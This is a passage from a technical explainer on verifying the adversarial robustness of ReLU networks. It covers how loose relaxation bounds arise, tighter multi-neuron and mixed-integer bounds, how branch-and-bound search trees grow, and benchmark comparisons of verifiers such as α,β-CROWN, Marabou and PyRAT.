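The network with the most stable neurons was the fastest to verify, and the one with the fewest was the slowest. The networks in between did not follow this pattern. The Madry network had almost as many stable neurons as the fastest network, but took more than three times as long to verify. The Madry network also took longer than the TRADES network, which had less than half as large a share of stable neurons.

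On a larger network at ε = 0.3, the consistency method kept 52.5% of the neurons stable, while the other three methods kept at most 0.1%. But α,β-CROWN did not prove any image robust on any of the four networks. Halving the number of unstable neurons in a large network can still leave too many for a search to finish.

The new method lowered accuracy on MNIST only slightly when used alone, but sometimes by more when Liu and colleagues combined it with another method. Adding it to Madry training lowered test accuracy by 3.9 and 5.7 percentage points on the two smaller architectures, but by only 0.4 points on the largest. On the largest network, the share of images proved robust at ε = 0.2 rose from 0.2% to 83.4%, and the mean verification time fell by 88 seconds.

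Such gains cannot be credited to the number of unstable neurons alone, because training changes all the weights. Liu and colleagues expect their method to both stabilise neurons and tighten their bounds, and it also changes how robust the network is. For the architecture in the table, combining the method with Madry training at ε = 0.2 raised the share of stable neurons by 26.2 points and cut the mean time by 12.3 seconds. But the share of images proved robust fell by 11.8 points, and accuracy under a PGD attack fell by 12.8 points. Some of the time saved may have come from images that were no longer robust, for which an attack could quickly find a counterexample.

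## How loose the bounds are on a given input

Two inputs with the same number of unstable neurons can have very different relaxation gaps, because the gap depends on the size of each neuron's error, the weights in later layers, and relations between neurons that the bounds leave out.

### The error of one neuron

The triangle relaxation's error grows until z = 0 and then shrinks, because above zero the real output rises faster than the upper line. Its peak is therefore the height of that line at zero:

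largest error = −ul/(u − l)

Let w = u − l be the width of the interval and p = u/w the share of it above zero. The largest error is then p(1 − p)w. For a given width, this error is greatest when the interval is centred on zero (p = 1/2), where it equals w/4.

In work on counterexample-guided branching, Li and colleagues define the relaxation error as the area between the linear bounds and the ReLU. For the triangle relaxation this area is −ul/2, so doubling both l and u quadruples the area but only doubles the largest vertical gap between the bounds and the ReLU.

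Suppose a network has one hidden layer, with ten unstable neurons that each enter the margin with weight −1. On input A each neuron's sum ranges from −0.1 to 1.9, and on input B from −1 to 1. The neurons' relaxation errors can total at most 0.95 on A and 5 on B, so the relaxation gap cannot exceed these values. The gap is usually smaller, because the errors rarely all peak at the same point. In the earlier two-neuron network at a = 0, the errors could total 2, but the gap was 1.

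### How later weights change the error

If a neuron has a positive weight in the margin, the margin is lowest when the neuron's output is lowest. The triangle's two lower edges match the real ReLU, so the neuron adds no error there. If five of the ten neurons above had weight +1, both totals would halve. The benefit is smaller for CROWN because it replaces the two lower edges with a single line, αz, which lies below the real ReLU on at least one side of zero.

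In a deeper network, a neuron's effective weight combines all the paths from it to the margin. Suppose a neuron feeds two always-on neurons, each with weight 1, and these enter the margin with weights +2 and −2. The paths cancel in a backward pass, so the first neuron's error disappears. On another input, the neuron with weight +2 may be always off. The first neuron's effective weight is then −2, and its error is doubled.

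Liao and colleagues work through a case in which the later neuron is unstable too. Neuron a, with a sum between −1 and 1, feeds neuron b with weight c, and b feeds the output with weight d. The interval of b is also centred on zero. They ask how much the relaxation of a raises the upper bound on the output:

- If c and d have opposite signs, it has no effect.
- If both are positive, it adds at most cd/4.
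- If both are negative, it adds nothing when b is well below zero at the relaxation's worst point, and up to cd/2 when b is well above zero there.

In the last case the effect depends on where the worst point lies, so it can differ between inputs even when the weights and the bounds on both neurons are the same.

### Lost dependence between neurons

An earlier example showed how interval bounds go wrong when two neurons receive the same sum. Take a similar pair, with the sum s between −1 and 1:

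ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1)

The true minimum of the first output minus the second is 0. Interval bounds put the first output between 0 and 1.1 and the second between 0 and 0.9, which gives a lower bound of −0.9 on the difference.

Linear bounds preserve the dependence on s, but they recover only part of the precision that intervals lose. The second neuron's upper line is 0.45(s + 1). If the first neuron's lower line has slope 0, the difference between the two lines is lowest at s = 1. If it has slope 1, the difference is lowest at s = −1. Both slopes give a bound of −0.9, no better than intervals. The best slope is 0.45, which makes the two lines parallel and improves the bound to −0.405.

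*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* builds whole networks from such pairs. In its paired-bias convolutional networks, the score of the correct class is a constant Γ plus the average of many such differences, and all other scores are zero. The correct class therefore scores at least Γ on every input, so these networks have no decision boundary and their robustness radius is infinite.

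If every pair had the ranges in the example, the interval bound on the margin would be Γ − 0.9 and the triangle bound Γ − 0.405. The interval bound would be enough for a proof at Γ = 1, the triangle bound would be needed at Γ = 0.5, and the verifier would have to search at Γ = 0.1. One split raises a single pair's contribution by at most 0.605, and averaging divides this gain by the number of pairs. If the sums of 32 pairs could vary independently, every path in the search tree at Γ = 0.1 would need at least 17 splits, giving the tree more than 130,000 leaves. With 64 pairs, it would have over 8 billion.

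The researchers tested 46 such instances, with Γ from 0.001 to 1, and gave each of five verifiers 600 seconds per instance. The best two, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, each proved 36. The failures are good evidence that lost dependence alone can cause timeouts, because being near a decision boundary cannot explain them. But the instances also varied in depth, image size and number of pairs, and the totals do not separate these effects.

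A second construction uses mutually exclusive activation patterns. The pre-activation values of two neurons always add up to 2γ, where γ is a positive constant, so they can never both be negative and the larger is always at least γ. A relaxation that treats the neurons separately may allow both to be off at once, because each can be off on its own. The network then takes the minimum over all pairs, which it computes as a − ReLU(a − b). Interval bounds also lose dependence here, because they treat the two occurrences of a as independent. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1.1, their minimum cannot be negative, but interval bounds allow −1.1.

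PyRAT proved all 14 of these instances and α,β-CROWN proved 13, but NeuralSAT proved only 6 and Marabou 2. The construction shows that a simple relation between two neurons can be enough to make some verifiers fail. It does not separate the effect of loose bounds from other sources of difficulty, because many neurons were also unstable and the margin was sensitive to many input coordinates.

The corner construction subtracts many ReLUs from a constant. At sampled points in the region, the slope of the margin was the same within measurement resolution, so the local structure was as simple as the measure allows. Verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds became looser, because of the scale of the ReLUs. When a ReLU switches at the unperturbed input and the absolute values of its weights sum to A, its input ranges from −εA to εA, and the largest error of the triangle relaxation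 is εA/2. The tests used ε = 0.2 and values of A up to a million, so the error for a single neuron could reach 100,000.

### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

Better slopes cannot raise the bound of −0.405 for the pair above, an example of a general limit. For a single ReLU with known bounds, the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains all its possible behaviour. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no method that relaxes each neuron separately can do better than a linear program that includes all the triangles, with each neuron's bounds also found by linear programming. The same limit applies to methods that optimise the dual problem, which replaces neuron values with multipliers on the constraints.

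To measure how much this limit matters, Salman and colleagues computed the optimal bound for whole test sets, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared it with a fast backward pass that sets its slopes by a fixed rule, and with a mixed-integer solver limited to an hour per image. The table gives the share of MNIST test images that each method proved robust on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last column gives the highest share that could be robust, given the counterexamples found.

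| Training | ε | Fast pass | Best single-neuron bound | Mixed-integer solver | Possible maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.57% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 86.60% | 89.96% | 94.22% | 95.82% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 33.15% | 39.83% | 40.15% | 40.15% |

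On the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the optimal bound proved robustness for about 10% more of the images than the fast pass did. At least another 27% are robust, but no bound of this type can prove it. This limit has little effect with certified training, where the optimal bound missed only 0.32% of the images at ε = 0.3.

The same researchers estimated the robustness radius of ten images from each data set. On MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded was typically 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the optimal bound could prove. Some of that difference may come from the attack, which can miss closer counterexamples.

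Bounds become loose because bounding each neuron introduces some error and because the analysis loses the dependence between neurons in a layer. Depth makes them looser, because loose bounds in early layers widen the intervals in later ones.

### Tighter bounds and what they cost

The table applies the main methods to the pair ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1).

| Method | Lower bound | Main cost on each input |
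|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.9 | About two runs of the network |
| CROWN, slope 0 or 1 | −0.9 | Backward passes |
| Optimised slopes | −0.405 | Around a hundred times as many passes |
| Linear programming | −0.405 | Up to two linear programs per neuron |
| Joint constraint on both neurons | 0 | Finding the constraint and optimising its multiplier |
| Second neuron exact | 0 | One binary variable |

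**Optimised slopes.** A common rule for the lower line is to use slope 1 if u is larger than −l and slope 0 otherwise, because this gives the smaller area. But the rule is applied to each neuron separately, and the best slope also depends on the rest of the network. For the pair, the rule gives 1, but the best slope is 0.45, which α-CROWN can find. The best slopes for the final bound may not be the best ones for bounding a neuron in the middle of the network, so a verifier can optimise a separate set for each neuron it bounds, but this takes a lot of memory. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* introduced the verifier MN-BaB, which saves memory by sharing one set among all the neurons in a layer.

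**Linear programming** keeps both lower edges of each triangle, so it doesn't need to choose slopes. Each linear program takes polynomial time, but the tightest version solves two programs for every neuron that needs bounds, and then one for every wrong class. The programs within a layer are independent, so they can run in parallel.

**Constraints over several neurons** can give tighter bounds than the single-neuron limit allows. For the pair, the constraint that the first output is at least as large as the second gives the exact answer. MN-BaB adds such constraints with multipliers, which it optimises by gradient ascent together with the slopes. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also goes beyond the limit, but it still relaxes one output at a time, as a function of all the neuron's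 inputs instead of only their weighted sum.

Without any search, joint constraints let MN-BaB prove more images but make it slower. On a lightly regularised CIFAR-10 network called ResNet6-A, the constraints raised the number of images proved from 30 to 39 out of 100, and the average time from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds. On ResNet6-B, which has the same architecture but stronger regularisation, the number rose from 58 to 61 and the time from 0.7 to 4.1 seconds. The constraints help more when MN-BaB also searches, because they reduce the number of subproblems by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

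**Partial mixed-integer programming**, the method of Liao and colleagues, describes a few neurons exactly with binary variables and leaves the rest relaxed. For the pair, making the second neuron exact is enough, because the difference is at least 0 when that neuron is off and 0.2 when it is on. The method bounds the network layer by layer and selects a new set of exact neurons for each neuron it bounds.

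Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons that are not relaxed, so it matters which ones are chosen. Liao and colleagues first solve the fully relaxed problem and find its worst point. They then estimate, for each neuron, how much the bound would change if that neuron had its correct output there. The estimate is never too low, so a neuron with an estimate of zero can safely stay relaxed. On one CIFAR-10 image, four neurons chosen this way tightened the bounds as much as 24 chosen by an older rule. That rule multiplies the width of each neuron's interval by the size of its outgoing weight. It ignores the sign of the weight, so it can select neurons whose error has no effect.

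The next table shows results for one image at the third layer of the MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. The width is the distance between a neuron's lower and upper bounds, averaged over the layer.

| Exact neurons | Time | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.761 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.371 |
| 20 | 42.1 s | 1.146 |
| 29 | 373.1 s | 1.001 |
| 116 (all) | 3,300 s | 0.895 |

The first 20 neurons achieved 71% of the possible reduction in about 1% of the time that the full calculation took.

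Verification time also depends on ε. For one image on an MNIST network with six layers of 500 neurons, each call to the optimiser took 1.4 seconds on average at ε = 0.035, but 44.6 seconds at ε = 0.1. The image stops being robust at an ε of about 0.11.

### When a tighter bound saves time

A tighter bound removes the need for a search if it brings the relaxation gap below the worst-case margin. Otherwise, it may still shorten the search. If the quick bound was already enough to verify the input, computing a tighter one is wasted work.

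Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, measured both effects in the verifier Marabou. They compared three versions that differed only in the bounds computed at the start of each run. The first used DeepPoly, a fast single-neuron method similar to CROWN. The second added joint constraints on two or three selected neurons, and the third added them on groups covering nearly all the unstable neurons. Each query had a limit of 14,100 seconds, almost four hours. The table shows four of the six MNIST networks, with the average time for solved queries in brackets. A leaky ReLU has a small slope below zero, where an ordinary ReLU is flat.

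| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Selected neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |

On the 8 × 100 network, Marabou solved at least 65 queries with constraints on a few neurons that it could not finish with DeepPoly. On the 5 × 100 network, constraints on nearly all neurons kept it from finishing at least 57 queries that it had solved with DeepPoly. But on the last network, only the bounds that took the most computation solved every query. Across all six networks, the three versions solved 202, 301 and 94 of the 344 queries.

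Shmuel and Katz also found dozens of easy queries that Marabou solved faster with DeepPoly alone. The results for the last two networks in the table are less general than those for the first two, because all 36 queries on each network use a single image at four values of ε.

The pattern was similar for MN-BaB on individual images. Its joint constraints and new branching rule made little difference on easy problems, but the hardest took up to 33 times as long without them.

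Verifiers usually tighten bounds progressively, starting with a quick bound and computing a tighter one only if the first fails. Suppose the quick bound takes c₁ seconds and proves a fraction p of the inputs, while the tighter one takes c₂ seconds. Running the quick bound first takes c₁ + (1 − p)c₂ seconds per input on average, compared with c₂ for using the tighter bound alone, so it saves time when c₁ is less than p × c₂. On ResNet6-A, the quick bound took 0.4 seconds and proved 30% of the images, so running it first saved time if the tighter bound took more than about 1.3 seconds. On a benchmark whose builders have removed every image that the quick bound can prove, p is zero and running it first only adds time.

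Verifiers combine faster methods with slower, more precise ones in different ways. MN-BaB computes a DeepPoly bound for each subproblem before it refines the bound with joint constraints. Shmuel and Katz use their joint constraints only at the start of a run, because repeating them for every subproblem would take too long. Liao and colleagues run α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then use partial mixed-integer programming only on the images that remain unsolved.

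On the MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, this combination left 13% of the images undecided and took 46 seconds per image on average. α,β-CROWN alone left 50% undecided with a limit of 2,000 seconds. On the larger CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the undecided share fell from 20% to 11%, but the average time rose from 373 to 417 seconds. The ResNet trained for easy verification took no longer than before, because none of its images reached the second stage.

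Progressive tightening has no such benefit for a non-robust input whose counterexample the attack has missed. No bound can prove such an input robust, so the verifier runs every tightening stage before it begins to search.

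## How the search tree grows

When the best available bound is below zero, the verifier has to search, and its running time becomes much harder to predict. The running time depends on how many subproblems the search creates and how long each one takes to bound. Two inputs with similar first bounds can need trees that differ in size by a factor of thousands.

### The algorithm

Bunel and colleagues showed that several early verifiers, including Reluplex, are versions of one branch-and-bound procedure. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the whole region. It then repeats these steps:

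1. Choose an open subproblem and take it off the list.
2. Split it in two, either at an unstable neuron (z ≥ 0 in one half, z < 0 in the other) or by cutting the range of one input coordinate.
3. Compute a lower bound on the margin in each half, and run the real network at one or more points, such as the point where the relaxation is lowest.
4. If the margin at any of those points is negative, stop and report a counterexample.
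5. Discard each half whose lower bound is above zero, and put the others on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the input is robust.

Verifiers can differ in which subproblem they take next, where they split it and how they bound the halves. Tighter bounds take longer to compute at each node but reduce the number of nodes. On 20 questions about small aircraft networks, Bunel and colleagues measured average times per node from 0.0015 seconds, for the early verifier Planet, to 2.11 seconds, for a version that recomputed every neuron's bounds by linear programming. The versions that spent longer on each node needed far fewer nodes.

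### Why most trees stay far below the maximum

Each unstable neuron can be on or off, so U unstable neurons allow up to 2^U combinations. A tree that separates all of them has 2^U leaves and 2^(U+1) − 1 nodes. For U = 100, that is about 10³⁰ leaves.

Most searches end far sooner because a branch closes as soon as its bound rises above zero, usually while most neurons are still unsplit. If U is 100 and a branch closes after ten splits, that one proof covers 2⁹⁰ combinations. A split can also narrow the ranges of other neurons enough to make them stable, so the verifier doesn't have to split them.

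Many combinations are also impossible. With two input coordinates, each first-layer neuron switches state along a straight line, and 50 lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 pieces, so at most 1,276 of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations can occur. This limit doesn't help with images, because when there are at least as many coordinates as neurons, every combination of first-layer states may be possible.

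Measured trees are small by this standard. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* reports the mean number of subproblems for instances that α,β-CROWN proved only after branching. Without extra constraints, the mean ranged from 907 on a TinyImageNet benchmark to 63,810 on a CIFAR-10 network. A full tree of that size would split only about 9 to 15 neurons along each path, although these networks have thousands. The means exclude runs that timed out, whose trees may be much larger.

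### How a small difference becomes a timeout

A simple model shows why the cost rises so abruptly. It is an illustration, not a description of any real verifier. Suppose that the first bound falls short of zero by D, and that every split raises the bound by s in both halves. Counting a bound of zero as a proof, every branch closes after D/s splits, and the full tree has

2^(D/s + 1) − 1 nodes

The search tree has 2,047 nodes if D/s is 10 and about 2.1 million if D/s is 20. At an assumed 5,000 nodes a second, the first search takes less than half a second and the second takes seven minutes. If D/s is 22, the search takes 28 minutes, well beyond the usual time limits.

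The shortfall D is the relaxation gap minus the worst-case margin. With s = 0.05 and a gap of 1.2, verifying an input with a margin of 0.7 takes 2,047 nodes, while verifying one with a margin of 0.2 takes 2.1 million. Both inputs are robust, and a single backward pass takes the same time on each.

The model also explains why a longer time limit helps so little. Ten times as much time allows only 3.3 more levels of splitting, so a search that could previously close a shortfall of 20 splits can now close one of about 23.

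In real searches, unlike in the model, the two halves rarely gain equally. In the five-node tree worked through earlier, the first split raised the bound by 1 on one side and by nothing on the other. Suppose that one half gains 3s and the other gains s. Closing a shortfall of 20s then takes 5,489 nodes, compared with 2.1 million when both halves gain s. If one half closed at every split, 20 splits would take 41 nodes.

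A good splitting rule picks the most useful neurons first, so later splits tend to improve the bound less, and the tree grows larger than one would expect from the early progress. Later splits can also improve it more, when several of them together make other neurons stable. For an input very close to the decision boundary, the bound around the worst point has to become almost exact.

### Proofs need every branch, counterexamples need one

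The verifier must close every branch to prove an input robust, so the order in which it visits them does not change the total work if the branches share no information. Order can matter a great deal when the input is not robust, because the verifier can stop once it finds one real point with a negative margin. In a full tree with 20 levels of splits, a search that always chose the correct half would reach a given leaf after bounding 41 nodes, while the worst order could require bounding all 2.1 million.

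Search time is hard to predict for non-robust inputs. The search may end at its first node or run until the time limit, depending on where the counterexample lies and which branches the verifier tries first.

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, tested how much the order matters. Their verifier, Oliva, gives each open node a score:

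score = λ × depth/K + (1 − λ) × B/B_min

B is the node's negative lower bound, B_min is the lowest such bound, K is the number of ReLU neurons in the network, and λ was 0.5. A very negative bound suggests that a counterexample may be near. So does a bound that is still negative at a deep node, because the relaxation there has less room for error. At a depth of ten in a network with 3,172 neurons, depth/K is only 0.003, so the bound largely decides the order.

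One version of Oliva always follows the highest score. Another takes random branches, often at first and less often later, so that it does not get stuck following a misleading score. The baseline used the same bounds and splitting rule and differed only in visiting nodes in the order it created them.

The 690 instances came from five networks, and the researchers chose ε for each image so that the baseline needed more than one node. Each run had a time limit of 1,000 seconds. The table compares the baseline with the version that always follows the score.

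| Network | Instances | Baseline solved | Oliva solved | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 1.04 |
| MNIST, four layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 2.95 |

Oliva's gain over the baseline came from non-robust inputs. Where both methods found a counterexample, Oliva's median speed-up was about 2.5 on the base CIFAR-10 network and about 3 on the deep one. On inputs that turned out to be robust, Oliva took about as long as the baseline, so the extra instances it solved are probably mostly non-robust.

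The largest speed-up was 81 times, but the largest ratios occurred where the baseline took about 1,000 seconds. If the baseline ran out of time in those cases, its true running time is unknown. The published algorithms compute bounds without first running an attack, so a verifier that starts with a strong attack might gain less from reordering its search.

An order that is better on average can be worse for some inputs. The baseline solved eight instances that the score-following version missed, and 13 that the randomised version missed in a single run. Even for one input and one method, the result can depend on chance. On one non-robust instance, an earlier tree-search method with a fixed policy found no counterexample even when it ran past the time limit, but repeated runs of the randomised version did find one.

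### Choosing what to split

For a robust input, the tree can shrink only if branches close earlier, which depends heavily on the choice of split. Bunel and colleagues compared their two rules for cutting the input region on the small aircraft networks, keeping everything else the same. One rule cuts the longest side, and the other chooses the cut using estimated bounds. On their 20-question subset, the rule based on estimated bounds reduced the number of nodes by about a factor of ten.

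They also designed a score for choosing which neuron to split. Its main term multiplies the largest error of the neuron's triangle by the neuron's effect on the margin, and counts only when a higher output from the neuron would lower the margin. A second term estimates how the neuron's bias would change the bound. The verifier computes the scores of all unstable neurons in one backward pass, so choosing a split takes little time even in a large network. Because the scores depend on the neurons' bounds, which vary between images, the best first split for one image may be useless for another.

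On a digit classifier with 784 input pixels, one version of branch and bound recomputed the tightest available bounds at every node but always split the first unstable neuron in the earliest layer that had one. It solved none of the easier questions within 100 seconds. The version that chose splits by score used looser bounds and did better on these questions than a mixed-integer solver. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the splitting rule, because the two versions also used different bounds, but it does show that tight bounds alone are not enough when each node takes so long that the verifier can visit only a few.

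The scores have weaknesses too. On a smaller digit network, where more splits fitted into the time limit, the advantage over the mixed-integer solver shrank on harder questions, and the solver was slightly ahead on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the estimates become unreliable after many splits. The scores also worked badly on artificial networks whose neurons were strongly correlated. In these networks, splitting one neuron changes the ranges of many others, but the score is calculated as if everything else stayed the same.

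### Neurons or input coordinates

Cutting an input coordinate's range narrows the ranges of neurons in every layer, while splitting a neuron in a late layer may not narrow the ranges in earlier layers. But a cut helps less when the input has more coordinates. If a first-layer neuron has equal weights on all its inputs, halving the range of one coordinate narrows the neuron's range by 10% with five inputs and by 0.06% with 784. Cutting every coordinate once produces 32 boxes with five inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ with 784.

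Verifiers therefore usually cut the input region for small control networks and split neurons for image classifiers. Bunel and colleagues found that their input-cutting methods did well on the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, but much worse on the digit network. However, on the networks with correlated neurons, which had 5 to 25 inputs, the two input-cutting methods did worst of all, so a small number of inputs does not guarantee success.

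A search that splits neurons must finish after at most U splits on any path, but a search that cuts the input has no such limit, since a box can always be cut again. For a robust input, the boxes eventually become small enough for their bounds to be positive, but if the worst-case margin is exactly zero, the cutting may never end.

### Settling neurons and learning from closed branches

A neuron that the verifier proves stable at one node needs no split below that node. If the verifier proves k neurons stable there, the maximum number of combinations left below falls by a factor of 2^k. Proving a neuron stable near the root saves far more work than proving it stable near a leaf. VeriStable, the extension of NeuralSAT described earlier, therefore tries to prove more neurons stable during the search.

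Ordinary branch and bound forgets a branch once it has closed it. A method called BICCOS, which *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* introduces, turns closed branches into constraints on the rest of the search. Suppose that the verifier has proved the margin positive wherever neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Let a₁ and a₃ be 1 when the neurons are on and 0 when they are off. The verifier can then add the constraint

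a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1

Both neurons may in fact be off at some points. The constraint, called a cut, removes those points because they cannot contain a counterexample.

In this form the cut doesn't help in the rest of the same tree, because every other branch already has one of the two neurons on and so satisfies it. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the proof and checking whether the bound is still positive. If the bound is positive with only neuron 3 fixed off, the cut becomes a₃ ≥ 1, and the verifier can treat neuron 3 as on everywhere else. Before the main search, BICCOS can also grow several shallow trees with different splits, since a cut learned in one tree may help in another.

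Search order now matters for proofs as well, because branches share information. BICCOS visits the nodes nearest the root first. Branches there close after fewer splits, so they give shorter, stronger cuts.

The next table shows the mean number of subproblems per instance for instances that needed branching and ended in a proof. The first five rows are for networks from one benchmark collection, with a limit of 200 seconds per instance. The cuts come from the basic method, without the extra trees.

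| Network or set | Subproblems, no cuts | Subproblems, with cuts | Proved, no cuts | Proved, with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 63,810 | 18,614 | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 18,106 | 9,804 | 47.5% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 20,987 | 7,546 | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 | 26,609 | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 3,145 | 3,331 | 71.0% | 76.5% |
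| CIFAR-100 set | 1,886 | 1,465 | 59.5% | 62.5% |

With cuts, the mean tree size fell by roughly half to two thirds on the first three networks, even though the verifier also proved more instances. On CNN-A-Mix-4 it rose seventeenfold. The mean with cuts includes harder instances that the other run never finished, and a few very large trees among them could account for the rise even if the cuts enlarged no tree.

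Cuts also take time to produce. The shallow trees added about 2 to 10 seconds and the shortening of cuts about 3 to 20 seconds on hard instances. Cuts can therefore lengthen verification for an input that would have needed only a brief search.

### Shrinking the region after a split

Each split also restricts which inputs remain possible, and Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses this to tighten bounds throughout the network. Their example has two inputs, with x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1, and two neurons:

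z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6

z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7

At the start z₁ ranges from −2 to 22 and z₂ from −13 to 5, so both neurons are unstable. In the half where neuron 1 is off, x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ must be at least 5/7. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ can be at most 1. In this smaller box z₂ is at most −2.71, so neuron 2 is also off. One split has settled both neurons, so this half needs no further splitting.

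The method has two forms. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box, as in the example, and then re-evaluates the stored bounds over the smaller box. Complete clipping applies the constraint directly when it bounds each selected neuron. This takes more computation but gives tighter bounds, because a box cannot represent a slanted boundary exactly.

Zhou and colleagues tested both forms inside α,β-CROWN on three benchmarks where the verifier cuts the input region: ACAS Xu, lsnc (neural controllers) and nn4sys (networks for computer systems). The figures are totals for each benchmark, so they do not show how the savings varied between instances.

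| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million, 281 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| lsnc | 142 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.33 million, 84 s |
| nn4sys | 4.44 million, 1,581 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping produced the fewest subproblems on all three benchmarks, cutting them by 96% on lsnc. But the running time on lsnc fell by only about a quarter, and on nn4sys the run took 80% longer than without clipping. A smaller tree reduces the running time only if the extra work at each node does not cancel the saving.

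The balance shifts when the tree is very large. One task was to verify the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days. It finished in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping, after 2.63 billion subproblems, and in about 22 hours with complete clipping, after 1.11 billion.

Clipping also helps when the verifier splits neurons. On the CIFAR-100 set, it raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 without learned cuts, and from 121 to 131 with them. Clipping and learned cuts therefore save at least partly different work.

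### What is known about the worst case

Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result Bunel and colleagues credit to Katz and others (2017). An efficient method for every instance would therefore give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

Zhou and colleagues give 2^U as the worst case for exact verifiers that distinguish the states of neurons, whether by branching or with one binary variable per unstable neuron. If each neuron's activation has up to K linear pieces, the worst case becomes K^U. These figures apply only to such verifiers and do not rule out a faster method of another kind.

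## The same input under different verifiers

The worst-case margin depends only on the network and the input region, but the bounds and the search tree also depend on the verifier. An input that times out in one tool may therefore take seconds in another. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* compares five verifiers on 225 constructed instances and 120 instances from two competition benchmarks. All runs used a 32-core server, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it normally runs on a graphics processor. The table shows how many instances each verifier solved in seven of the groups.

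| Instances | Number | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive pairs | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | Unsupported |
| Corner constructions | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | Unsupported |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Close to the boundary | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Contractive networks | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| MNIST_FC | 90 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 47 | 37 |
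| Oval21 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 3 |

PyRAT did far better than Marabou on the mutually exclusive pairs, but on Oval21 Marabou solved 20 instances and PyRAT solved eight. Which benchmark was harder also depended on the tool. Marabou solved 67% of Oval21 and 42% of MNIST_FC, while PyRAT solved 27% of Oval21 and 52% of MNIST_FC.

Verifiers can take very different amounts of time even when they all succeed. All five verifiers proved all 50 instances on the contractive networks, in which each layer shrinks any change to the input. Their average times ranged from 2 seconds for nnenum to 232 seconds for NeuralSAT.

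### Failures that are not timeouts

A tool may fail on an input only because it doesn't support the network. Of the 225 constructed instances, Marabou timed out or returned "unknown" on 41 and gave an error on 57. The errors match the three groups of networks that Marabou did not support, so they are not evidence of how difficult the inputs are.

Whether failures are classified as errors or timeouts affects the ranking. α,β-CROWN proved 193 of the 225 instances (86%) and PyRAT 160 (71%). If we leave out the 40 instances recorded as errors for PyRAT, its rate is also 86%. But 22 of those 40 appear to be polynomial networks, which another table in the same paper lists as timeouts. If we count those 22 as timeouts and leave out only the other 18, PyRAT's rate is 77%.

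Some unfinished runs also stop long before the limit. PyRAT left 12 of the 31 near-boundary instances unproved, but its average time on that group was 99 seconds. Twelve runs at the 600-second limit would have raised the average above 230 seconds, so most of these runs must have ended early without an answer, and a longer limit would not have helped them.

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, found the same problem on a larger scale. König ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images per network, ε = 0.012 and a one-hour limit. On the 2,500 instances from CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU neurons, each of the five verifiers that ran on a single processor core returned at least 1,400 errors, mostly because of the network's structure or for undefined reasons. Neurify, one of the five, solved 37% of all the instances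 but 83% of those on which it did not return such an error.

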